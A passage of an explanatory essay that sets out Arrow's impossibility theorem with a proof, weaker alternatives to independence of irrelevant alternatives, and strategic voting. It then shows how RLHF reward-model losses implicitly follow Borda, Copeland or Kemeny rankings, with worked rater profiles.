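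A ranking with nearly the fewest possible pairwise disagreements with the raters may still lack the properties for which people choose Kemeny. In the earlier five-rater profile, Borda ranks the first choice of most raters second. Its ranking has 5 disagreements, against a minimum of 4, which is well within the approximation guarantee.

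## What does Arrow's theorem prove, and what do the three rules give up?

Borda can pass over a majority favourite, Copeland leaves many ties, and Kemeny is hard to compute. Arrow's theorem concerns a different fault, which all three rules share. Kenneth Arrow proved it around 1950, while he was still a graduate student:

*Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of raters. If a rule turns every profile into a complete, transitive ranking and satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, then one of the raters is a dictator.*

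### What the conditions require

Arrow required the rule to handle every profile because people often choose a rule before they know what anyone prefers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The result must be a ranking, possibly with ties, so it can't contain a cycle. Arrow asked for a full ranking rather than just a winner because the group may not know in advance which options will be available. Maskin (2020) explains in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* that if the top option turns out to be unavailable, the group can move on to the next.

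*Unanimity* means that if every rater puts a above b, so does the collective ranking.

A *dictator* is a rater whose preferences always prevail. In every profile where this rater puts a above b, the collective ranking does too. If some profiles never occur, a rater can agree with every result without having any influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who copies whoever is next to him. Two of the three votes are always identical, so the majority always agrees with Zelig. But Arrow requires that every profile can occur, so a dictator prevails even when all the others disagree.

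*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) means that the collective order of a and b depends only on how each rater orders a and b. If raters re-rank other options but keep their order of a and b, the collective order of a and b must stay the same.

The main attraction of IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

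| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump > Kasich > Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich > Trump > Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio > Kasich > Trump |

If only first places count, Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60 percent. Nobody would have changed their order of Trump and Kasich, so a rule that satisfies IIA must order the two the same way in both cases.

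It is easy to satisfy all but one of the conditions:

| Rule | Always gives a ranking | Unanimity | IIA | No dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority on every pair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always return alphabetical order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy one particular rater | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda, Copeland or Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### The proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows that any rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA and always returns a ranking must have a dictator. The proof identifies the dictator in four steps by following a single option as it moves from the bottom of the ballots to the top.

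**Step 1: if every rater ranks B first or last, the collective ranking also puts B first or last.** This holds even if half the raters put B first and the other half put it last. If it were false, the collective ranking would place some option A at least as high as B, and some other option C no higher than B. Now suppose every rater who ranks C below A moves C to just above A. Because every rater has B first or last, this changes nobody's order of A and B or of B and C. By IIA, the collective ranking still places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so it places A at least as high as C. But every rater now ranks C above A, so unanimity requires the collective ranking to put C above A, which is a contradiction.

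**Step 2: one rater can move B from last to first.** When B is last on every ballot, unanimity puts it last in the collective ranking. Suppose the raters then move B to the top of their ballots one at a time, changing nothing else. Once all of them have done so, unanimity puts B first. By step 1, B is always either first or last in the collective ranking, so it must jump from last to first when some particular rater moves it. This person is the pivotal rater. Profile I is the set of ballots just before the jump, and profile II is the set just after it.

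| Profile | Raters who moved earlier | Pivotal rater | Raters who have not moved | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| II | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| III | B first | A > B > C | B last | A > B > C |

**Step 3: the pivotal rater dictates the order of any two options A and C other than B.** In profile III, the pivotal rater ranks A above B and B above C, while all the others keep B where it was and order A and C however they like. Every rater orders A and B as in profile I, where B came last collectively, so by IIA the collective ranking puts A above B. Every rater orders B and C as in profile II, where B came first collectively, so by IIA the collective ranking puts B above C. By transitivity, it also puts A above C, even if everyone except the pivotal rater prefers C to A. By IIA, the same holds in every profile where the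 pivotal rater puts A above C, wherever B is on the ballots.

**Step 4: the same rater dictates the pairs that include B.** For any such pair, A and B, repeating the argument with a third option, C, moving up the ballots shows that some rater dictates every pair without C, including A and B. That rater must be the original pivotal rater, because the collective order of A and B changed between profiles I and II, although only the pivotal rater's ballot did. If anyone else dictated that order, it would have stayed the same. The pivotal rater therefore dictates every pair.

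Condorcet's cycle appears in step 3. Suppose there are three raters and the rule follows majorities whenever they are consistent. B then jumps to the top of the combined ranking when the second rater moves it. If the other two raters both prefer C to A, profile III consists of B > C > A, A > B > C and C > A > B, which is the smallest Condorcet cycle. IIA carries over two majority results, A over B and B over C, from profiles that need not contain a cycle. Transitivity then forces A above C, even though two of the three raters prefer C to A.

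### Which condition the three rules break

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny always return a ranking, as long as Kemeny has a fixed rule for choosing between tied rankings. None has a dictator, because they treat all raters alike. If one rater were a dictator, every rater would be, which is impossible when two of them disagree.

All three also satisfy unanimity. Suppose every rater puts a above b:

- Under Borda, a gets at least one point more than b from every ballot.
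- Under Copeland, a beats b, and it also beats every option that b beats, because everyone who puts b above some option c puts a above c as well. By the same reasoning, any option that beats a also beats b. So a has the higher score.
- Under Kemeny, take a ranking with b above a and swap the two. This removes one disagreement for every rater. For an option c between them, it cannot add any in total, because everyone who puts c above a also puts c above b, and everyone who puts b above c also puts a above c. A ranking with b above a therefore never has the fewest disagreements.

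Arrow's theorem therefore implies that all three rules break IIA. They do so in the 11-rater profile, where two raters rank A > B > C, five rank B > C > A and four rank C > A > B. Arrow's framework fixes the set of options, so the closest equivalent to withdrawing an option is for every rater to move it to the bottom of their ranking.

| Rule | Original profile | A at the bottom of every ballot | C at the bottom of every ballot |
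|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | C > B > A | B > C > A | A > B > C |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | B > C > A | A > B > C |
| Kemeny | B > C > A | B > C > A | A > B > C |

When A moves to the bottom, no rater changes the order of B and C, but Borda reverses it. C led B 13 points to 12, and now B leads 18 to 15. The four raters with C > A > B used to give C two more points than B, but with A last they give C only one more.

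Moving C to the bottom doesn't change any rater's order of A and B, but Kemeny's ranking changes from B above A to A above B, and Copeland's tie becomes a win for A. Six of the 11 raters prefer A to B both before and after the move. Kemeny's method originally placed B above A, against this majority, because the majority was the weakest in the cycle. With C at the bottom, there is no cycle, so the method follows the majority.

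Copeland and Kemeny can break IIA only when at least one of the two profiles contains a majority cycle or a tied pair. Otherwise both rules follow the majority on every pair, and the majority between a and b depends only on how raters order those two. Borda can break IIA even without cycles. In the earlier five-rater profile (three with A > B > C and two with B > C > A), Borda puts B first, but A overtakes B by 8 to 7 if the last two raters move C to the bottom.

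### Two common misreadings

Arrow's theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule fails at least one condition on at least one profile. It doesn't establish how often a rule fails or how much harm that does, so it doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, compare rules by the restrictions on raters' preferences under which each satisfies five standard conditions, including unanimity and IIA. They find that majority rule works for a larger class of restrictions than essentially any other rule. Copying a single rater's ballot satisfies IIA, so satisfying IIA isn't enough to make a rule better than one that doesn't.

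The theorem also does not imply that cycles are common. It requires a rule to handle every profile, so a single problematic profile is enough to rule it out, however unlikely that profile is. Most of the real elections described earlier had a Condorcet winner. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* quotes Arrow as saying of voting systems that "all can work badly at times".

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. But this follows only if a collective will has to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, which Arrow himself called value judgements. There are several ways to give up one of these conditions.

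### When preferences lie along a line

A rule doesn't have to handle profiles that never occur. The best-known restriction on profiles, published by Duncan Black in 1948, is that preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the options have a common order, such as from left to right or from cheap to expensive, and each rater has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Raters may disagree completely about the best option, as long as they agree on this common order.

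Black proved that if the number of raters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the majority comparisons always form a ranking. Suppose there are three options, L on the left, M in the middle and R on the right. No rater puts M last, so anyone who prefers L to M must rank them L > M > R, and therefore prefers L to R. If a majority prefers L to M, a majority must then also prefer L to R, which rules out the cycle where L beats M, M beats R and R beats L. The opposite cycle is impossible by symmetry.

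The top option in this ranking is the favourite of the median rater, who has as many raters' favourites on one side as on the other. The median rater and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer this option to any option further right, for example, and together they are a majority.

In the 11-rater profile, two raters put C last, five put A last and four put B last. Whichever option we place in the middle of the line, somebody ranks it last, so the preferences are not single-peaked. Morreau (2025) makes the same observation about the three-rater cycle in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

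With an even number of raters, ties can prevent the pairwise results from forming a ranking. Suppose one rater has C > A > B and the other has B > C > A, so their preferences are single-peaked in the order B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, so a ranking would have to tie A with C, but both raters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's remedy was to add an imaginary rater with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of raters odd.

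On single-peaked profiles with an odd number of raters, Copeland and Kemeny both return the majority ranking and satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Borda still fails IIA, as in the five-rater example above, where the preferences are single-peaked in the order A, B, C both before and after C moves to the bottom.

How useful this is depends on whether raters see the options along the same line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peakedness without making them agree on what is best. But options often differ in more than one respect, and then majority preferences can form a cycle even if every rater prefers the options closest to their own ideal.

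### Asking for less than a full ranking

We can also relax what the rule must return. One such rule puts a above b if every rater does, and otherwise treats them as tied. It satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator. Its strict preferences are transitive, but its ties are not. For example, if there are two raters, one with A > B > C and the other with C > A > B, the rule ties A with C and C with B but puts A above B.

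Amartya Sen proposed this way of weakening Arrow's ranking requirement but did not find the resulting rule attractive. It would declare every pair tied for the 11 raters, because there is no pair on which they all agree. Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule of this type has a similar drawback, since there is always a group of raters who get their way when they agree and who can each veto any collective preference that goes against their own.

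In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) ask only when one candidate should defeat another. They weaken IIA to a condition they call Coherent IIA, and prove that it and five widely satisfied conditions lead to a single method, which disregards the weakest majority in each cycle. Among the 11 raters, B defeats C and C defeats A, while neither A nor B defeats the other. B is the only undefeated option, as under Kemeny, but the result is not a complete ranking.

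### Kemeny and neighbouring options

In 1988 H. P. Young proposed a weaker condition, *local* IIA, which Kemeny satisfies. It requires any group of options in consecutive places in the collective ranking to keep the same order when all other options are removed.

Kemeny satisfies local IIA because it minimizes disagreements with the raters, summed over pairs of options. Suppose a group of options sits together in a Kemeny ranking, and a different order of that group would have fewer disagreements if the other options were removed. Using that order in the full ranking would not change any pair that includes an option outside the group. The total number of disagreements would therefore fall, so the original could not have been a Kemeny ranking.

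This explains which withdrawals can affect a Kemeny ranking. The 11 raters' Kemeny ranking is B > C > A. Removing A leaves B above C, and removing B leaves C above A. Removing C moves A above B, because C stood between them. More generally, if the top or bottom option withdraws, the others can keep their order. This is useful when a committee offers a job to candidates in ranked order until one accepts.

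Borda fails local IIA on the same profile. It ranks C > B > A, but if last-placed A is removed, B overtakes C. Copeland can fail too. With six options, for example, the numbers of pairwise wins can be 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the option with two wins may have beaten the one with three. These two are next to each other in the Copeland ranking, but they would swap places if the other four were removed.

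### Does IIA discard information about intensity?

A defender of Borda can object that the "irrelevant" options are often relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, IIA would prevent voters' rankings of Ralph Nader from affecting the collective order of George W. Bush and Al Gore. Gerry Mackie points out that Nader, unlike Abraham Lincoln, was on the ballot. In an example from Marc Fleurbaey, Ann and Bob each have a basket of fruit, and we want to know whether moving some fruit from one to the other would be fair. It seems relevant whether either would rather have the other's basket, but IIA excludes that preference because it concerns a third option, in which they swap baskets.

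Maskin objects that a rater's ballot can contain evidence of how strong a preference is. The four raters with C > A > B ranked A between C and B, which may indicate a stronger preference for C over B than if the two were adjacent. When A moves to the bottom, that evidence disappears, and Borda's order of B and C changes as a result.

The argument is more careful than Borda's claim that every step down a ballot is worth the same. Suppose a rater values three options at r, t and s, from highest to lowest, and an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the options considers each equally likely to have each value. If the rater ranks the third option between C and B, the gap between C and B is r − s. Otherwise, it is r − t or t − s, both of which are smaller. So a rater who puts another option between C and B sees, on average, a larger difference between them. Maskin notes that, without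 further assumptions, rankings support no other conclusion about intensity.

He therefore proposes a *modified IIA*. The collective order of a and b must stay the same if no rater changes the order of a and b or the number of options ranked between them. His 2020 version required the options between them to be the same ones. Modified IIA still excludes the spoiler in the Republican example, because no ballot ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich.

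Borda satisfies modified IIA because the gap in points between two options on a ballot depends only on how many places apart they are. Copeland and Kemeny violate it. Suppose the two raters with A > B > C change to C > A > B. A is still directly above B on their ballots, so Borda still puts B ahead of A by 4 points. But six of the 11 raters now have the ranking C > A > B, which makes it the Copeland and Kemeny ranking. Kemeny now puts A above B instead of below it, and Copeland puts A above B instead of tying them.

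### From modified IIA to Borda

Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and a set of conditions that nearly all familiar rules meet. Those conditions require a rule to handle every profile, treat raters alike, treat options alike, respond positively when an option gains support, and not jump when the raters' shares change slightly. The last condition, *ranking consistency*, is a weak form of reinforcement. If separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also win when the groups merge. Copeland and Kemeny satisfy this weak form, so modified IIA is the condition that separates them from Borda.

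Part of Maskin's proof covers the case where raters can submit only A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B. It assumes a continuum of raters, so only the share submitting each ranking matters. If a third submit each ranking, symmetry requires A and B to tie. Two thirds of the raters then put A one place above B, and the other third put B two places above A. Modified IIA therefore requires A and B to tie whenever two thirds of raters prefer A, however those raters divide between their two rankings. Positive responsiveness puts A ahead if more than two thirds prefer A, and B ahead if fewer do. Borda gives the same result, because each rater who prefers B gives B two more points than A, while each rater who prefers A gives A one more point than B.

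The 11 raters submit only these three rankings. Six prefer A to B, which is less than two thirds, so B ranks above A. Seven prefer B to C, which is also less than two thirds, so C ranks above B. Nine prefer C to A, which is more than two thirds, so C ranks above A. The result is the Borda ranking, C > B > A. If raters could submit no other rankings, Borda would even satisfy Arrow's original IIA, because the order of two options on a ballot would determine how far apart they were.

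Maskin left open whether the theorem holds for a finite number of raters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend it to that case in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*. They replace continuity with the condition that a rule must not react too strongly to a small change in raters' preferences.

Some such extra conditions are necessary with three options. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy modified IIA, unanimity and positive responsiveness and treat raters and options alike, but are not Borda. Maskin quotes one that lacks only ranking consistency. Let b₂ and b₁ be the shares of raters who put a two places and one place above b, and let b₋₂ and b₋₁ be the shares who put b above a by the same distances. The rule ranks a above b if

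(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0

Without the small shares added to each 6, this would be six times the difference between the two options' Borda scores per rater. Because of these shares, the rule can disagree with Borda, but only when the two scores are within about 0.04 points per rater of each other.

These exceptions disappear once there is a fourth option. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2024) proves that with finitely many raters and at least four options, a rule that satisfies modified IIA and treats all raters equally and all options equally must be Borda, Borda reversed, or a rule that always declares a complete tie. Adding unanimity leaves only Borda, without requiring positive responsiveness, continuity or ranking consistency. For infinitely many raters, the result also needs a technical condition, which unanimity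 guarantees.

This makes a strong case for Borda if modified IIA is the right condition, but a ballot is weak evidence of intensity, because raters whose preferences differ greatly in strength can submit the same one. Maskin also assumes an observer who cannot tell the options apart, which poorly describes someone who knows that several are near-copies of each other. Copies placed between two options widen the gap between them on the ballot without showing that anyone feels more strongly.

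Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, stress that Borda assigns the same arbitrary utilities to everyone, based only on rank. They try to weigh this against the loss from ignoring intensity of preference altogether. When majority rule and Borda disagree about a pair, they measure the loss from following majority rule as the Borda winner's lead in points, as a share of its score, and the loss from following Borda as the majority winner's lead in votes, as a share of its supporters. Averaged over possible preference profiles, the loss is smaller under majority rule.

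For the 11 raters, which rule gives up less depends on the pair. On B and C, majority rule gives up 1/13 and Borda gives up 3/7. On A and B, majority rule gives up 4/12 and Borda gives up 1/6. But adding two points to every place on the ballot would reduce the 4/12 to 4/34, reversing the second comparison, without changing the Borda ranking. Because the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, the result is weak evidence against Borda.

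### Utilities and grades

Raters can also report the intensity of their preferences directly, so that a rule doesn't have to infer it from rankings. If each rater gives every option a number for how much they value it, the group can rank options by their totals. The order of A and B then depends only on the numbers for A and B, so this method satisfies a version of IIA for utilities.

Sen showed that numerical ratings avoid Arrow's impossibility only if they are comparable between people. Suppose two raters give A 10 and B 0, while three give A 4 and B 5. A wins with a total of 32 to B's 15. If the three raters multiply all their numbers by ten, B wins by 150 to 140, although nobody's preferences have changed. Arrow's impossibility applies again if a rule must ignore such differences of scale.

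Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. John Harsanyi disagreed, and in 1955 he derived the sum of utilities from people's preferences between gambles. Maskin raises the common objection that someone's willingness to gamble doesn't measure how strongly they prefer something, and that it has doubtful moral relevance when no gamble is involved. Raters can also exaggerate their utilities, even with only two options.

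Whether to ask for more than rankings depends on the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rankings may be easier to defend as the sole input to a vote than as the basis for judging how well off people are. Sen argued that a planner making such judgements may need more information than rankings provide.

Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor" are a compromise between rankings and numerical scores. With an odd number of raters, a group can rank options by their median grade, the middle one when the grades are in order. This satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, without assuming that the distance between "good" and "acceptable" means anything. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more elaborate version, and late in his life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had not covered grading. Grading requires raters to share an understanding of the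 grades. If their thresholds for each grade can differ without limit, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

### Strategic raters

Arrow's theorem takes the ballots as given, but raters may misreport their preferences to get a better result. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this is almost unavoidable. If a rule always picks a single winner from the raters' rankings, and at least three options can win, then either one rater dictates the winner or there is some profile in which a rater gains by misreporting. In the 11-rater profile, C wins under Borda. If two of the five raters with B > C > A submit B > A > C instead, C drops to 11 points and their favourite, B, wins with 12. They do this by moving A, which has no chance of winning, and some authors defend IIA because it would prevent such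 moves. With the original ballots, Kemeny picks B, which the four raters with C > A > B like least. If all four submit A > C > B, A beats both rivals by 6 to 5 and wins. Restricting preferences can remove the problem. If they are single-peaked and raters report only their favourite, choosing the median gives nobody a reason to lie. Stanford's textbook chapter warns that people who rank chatbot answers may also have reasons to misreport, if they believe that certain patterns of answers will lead to results they prefer.

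## Which voting rule does a trained reward model follow?

Companies that train chatbots on human rankings rarely choose a voting rule, but their choice of loss function, a formula that measures how badly a model fits the data, determines whose preferences prevail when raters disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore treats loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences. The most common loss function implements Borda's rule under idealised conditions, and small changes to the labels or the loss produce Copeland's or Kemeny's rule instead.

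### From rankings to a trained chatbot

The standard training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already answer prompts.

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters rank them. Developers split each ranking into pairs, so A > B > C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote OpenAI's description of its own procedure from 2022, in which raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.
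2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a number, called its reward, so that answers people prefer tend to have higher rewards.
3. The developers train the chatbot to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Machine learning calls the chatbot at this stage a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

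Splitting rankings into pairs loses some information. Two raters with B > A > C and C > A > B produce the same pairs as two raters with A > B > C and C > B > A, although the first two raters' top choices are B and C and the other two's are A and C. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny need only the pairwise counts, so the loss doesn't affect them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Borda is the only positional rule that can be computed from these counts alone.

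The second step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring a to b depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable, which means minimising

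loss = −(sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)))

Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, so the rewards below are shifted to average zero.

In the ideal solution to the third step, the policy's probability of writing answer y is proportional to the starting model's probability of writing y multiplied by e^(βr(y)), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

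### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda

Suppose that N raters compare every pair of options, and that training can set each option's reward freely. During training, each comparison pushes the preferred option's reward up and the other's down. The size of the push is the probability that the model had given to the opposite result, so surprising comparisons push harder. At the minimum of the loss, the pushes on each option cancel:

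sum over all other options b of n(a, b) = N × (sum over all other options b of σ(r(a) − r(b)))

The left side is a's Borda score, and the right side is the number of pairwise votes the model predicts for a. The fitted rewards predict each option's total correctly, even though they may be wrong about every pair.

To see that the order must be Borda's, add N/2 to both sides, as if a also competed against itself and won half the votes. This gives Borda(a) + N/2 = f(r(a)), where

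f(t) = N × (sum over all options b, including a, of σ(t − r(b)))

Because f is the same increasing function of t for every option, one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the history of this result. Ernst Zermelo published the equation for the totals in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. All three assumed that the model correctly described how the preferences arose. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009 and stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

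Sometimes the loss has no minimum. For example, if one option wins every comparison, raising its reward always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty on the squares of the rewards. The penalty adds a positive multiple of t to f, so f still increases and the rewards still rank the options in Borda order.

In the 11-rater profile, where the Borda scores are 13 for C, 12 for B and 8 for A, the fitted rewards are about 0.25 for C, 0.12 for B and −0.37 for A. They give these predictions:

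| Comparison | Raters in favour | Model's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 54.5% | 37.8% | 16.7 points |
| B over C | 63.6% | 46.9% | 16.7 points |
| C over A | 81.8% | 65.1% | 16.7 points |

The model underestimates all three majorities by the same amount. This must happen if each option's total is right, because any error in A's favour against B must be balanced by an error against A in its comparison with C, and so on around the cycle. The 16.7-point underestimate corresponds almost exactly to the circular part of the margins, 11/3 for each pair, which the Borda rule removes.

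More data from the same raters would not improve the fit. To match all three percentages, A's reward would have to exceed B's by 0.18, B's exceed C's by 0.56 and C's exceed A's by 1.50. These differences add up to 2.25, but under any single reward function they must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this sum to measure how badly any such function must fit a cycle.

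Like Borda, training can rank the majority's favourite below another option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three prefer blue to red to green, and two prefer red to green to blue, which is the earlier five-rater profile with different names. The fitted rewards are about 0.62 for red, 0.31 for blue and −0.93 for green, so training favours red even though most people like blue best. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, and mention the usual criticism that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

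How much a small lead matters depends on the third step. Suppose C leads by one Borda point out of 33, and the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy writes C 41 percent of the time, B 36 percent and A 22 percent. With β = 20, it writes C 92 percent of the time and A almost never. The starting model matters too, because training multiplies its probabilities. If it wrote B four times as often as C, B would still be more common than C after training with β = 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and no separate reward model, also depends on the starting model. It can depart from Borda on CoVal's profiles.

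### Majority labels give Copeland

When several people judge the same pair, developers can replace their judgements with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's judgements as noise. Xiao and colleagues prove that rewards fitted to these majority labels follow the Copeland rule.

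The proof is the same as for Borda. After the replacement, an option receives all the votes in each comparison it wins by majority and none in the others. Its Borda score on the new labels is therefore N times its number of majority wins, so ranking by that score gives the Copeland ranking if no pair is tied.

In the 11-rater profile, each option wins one comparison and loses one, so all three rewards are zero. Training the chatbot on these rewards doesn't change how often it writes A, B or C.

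The effect is more troubling in the five-option profile with 19 raters. B has the highest reward with the original labels, but A has the highest with majority labels because it beats B, C and D by 10 votes to 9 each. A's reward is then about 0.91, B, C and D have zero, and E has −0.91. The model therefore predicts that 86 percent of people prefer A to E, although 14 of the 19 raters prefer E.

Majority labels also hide how divided the raters were. If 51 out of 100 people prefer one of two answers, training on all their labels gives that answer a reward 0.04 higher than the other's. With the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, and only a penalty or stopping training early keeps the gap finite. Discarding the minority's labels is reasonable if the other 49 people made mistakes, but hard to defend if they wanted something different.

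### Counting mistakes gives Kemeny

Another natural goal for a reward model is to put as many comparisons as possible in the right order. The number it gets wrong is

mistakes(r) = sum over all ordered pairs (a, b) of n(a, b) × (1 if r(b) > r(a), otherwise 0)

The number of mistakes is the Kemeny cost of the ranking that the rewards produce, because each mistake is a pair on which that ranking disagrees with a rater. Minimising mistakes therefore means finding a Kemeny ranking.

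The Bradley–Terry loss is a smooth substitute for this count, but it produces a different ranking here. The fitted order, C > B > A, agrees with 18 of the 11 raters' 33 comparisons, while Kemeny's order, B > C > A, agrees with 21. A developer who trained with this loss but chose between reward models by their accuracy on these comparisons would be using one voting rule for training and another for selection.

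The smooth Bradley–Terry loss is easier to minimise than the count of mistakes. The count stays constant as the rewards change, until two of them cross, so its slope gives training no direction. The Bradley–Terry loss slopes towards a better fit everywhere, and because it is convex, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no loss could keep this advantage and also return a Kemeny ranking for every profile. Training takes less computation partly because it solves an easier problem, whose answer can differ from Kemeny's.

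### Losses that imitate other rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose smooth losses meant to reproduce Copeland and Kemeny. Each loss applies to one comparison at a time, so it fits into ordinary training. Let Δ be the difference between the two rewards, and let y be 1 if the rater preferred the first option and −1 otherwise. The losses are:

- Soft Kemeny: σ(−yΔ/τ)
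- Soft Copeland: −y × tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ²

The temperature τ controls how abruptly the loss changes where the two rewards are equal. In Soft Copeland, k controls how quickly the effect of a larger lead levels off, and the last term keeps the rewards finite.

As τ approaches zero, the soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each misordered comparison and 0 for each correct one. An and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest loss then approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the model can produce. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which is difficult. For the 11 raters, C > A > B misorders 14 comparisons, and swapping either pair of neighbours raises the number to 15 or 21. If training starts with widely separated rewards in the order C > A > B, it can get stuck there and never find B > C > A, which misorders only 12.

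The case for Soft Copeland is much weaker. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the best rewards agree with the majority. The Bradley–Terry loss also has that property, yet it leads to Borda when there are several pairs. An and colleagues' other theorem shows how to use the final rewards to calculate an option's wins and losses under those same rewards. It holds for any rewards, however they were trained, so it doesn't show that these wins and losses match the raters' majorities.

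No loss that is a sum over individual comparisons can reproduce Copeland on every profile. If equal rewards minimize such a loss for each of two groups of raters, they also minimize it for the groups combined. Copeland doesn't follow this pattern. In the earlier example, it ties A, B and C within each group but ranks them strictly when the groups merge.

Soft Copeland instead follows Kemeny's rule at one extreme of its settings and Borda's at the other. As τ approaches zero, the formula's first term depends only on the sign of Δ, so the total rises with the number of misordered comparisons, which is Kemeny's criterion. If the λ term is large, the rewards stay small, where the tanh curve is almost a straight line, and the order is Borda's. In the 19-rater profile, both extremes put B first, whereas Copeland puts A first. Fitting the ordinary loss to majority labels is a simpler way to get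 Copeland's order, but it requires several raters for each pair.

An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven and nine options, fitting one reward per option directly, without a language model. They report that Soft Kemeny came closer than the Bradley–Terry loss to the Kemeny ranking, and that Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority. But Copeland and Kemeny both put a Condorcet winner first, so finding one does not show which rule a loss follows. They also report a large gap between the Bradley–Terry order and the Kemeny ranking when preferences came from a consistent scale of quality. If larger differences in quality produce larger majorities, Borda and Kemeny agree, so the gap probably comes from sampling noise or incomplete training rather than the voting rule.

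### When one rater labels each pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it follows a rule that can pass over a majority favourite. They argue that each pair of answers usually has only one label, because paying two people to judge it would double the cost. That single label is also the majority label, so ordinary training already follows Copeland. They prove that an answer that wins all its comparisons in such data gets the highest reward.

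The theorem is correct, but the winner in the data may not be the winner among the people. In the five-rater profile, three raters rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, so A is the Condorcet winner. Suppose that one rater, chosen at random for each pair, provides the label:

| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins both its comparisons | 36% |
| B wins both its comparisons | 40% |
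| The labels form a cycle, and all rewards are equal | 24% |

B comes first more often than A, even though every run satisfies the theorem. The average number of wins is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which is each option's Borda score divided by the number of raters. A real reward model learns from many prompts at once. If it treats similar prompts alike, the random labels average out and the result moves back towards Borda.

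When one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, there is no disagreement to resolve for that prompt. Free rewards would reproduce that person's ranking, as would any sensible voting rule. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it depends on the cost of labelling, and they recommend majority labels if developers begin to collect several judgements per pair.

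If a reward model is trained on only three labels, A over B, B over C and C over A, it gives A and B equal rewards, even though everyone who compared them preferred A. This violates unanimity if we count only the people who judged that pair.

### When some pairs get more comparisons

The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. If they skip a pair, the ranking can change completely. With three options and only two pairs, the model can match both percentages exactly, and the order of the third pair follows from them:

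| Pair that nobody compares | Order of the fitted rewards for the 11 raters |
|---|---|
| None | C > B > A |
| A and B | B > C > A |
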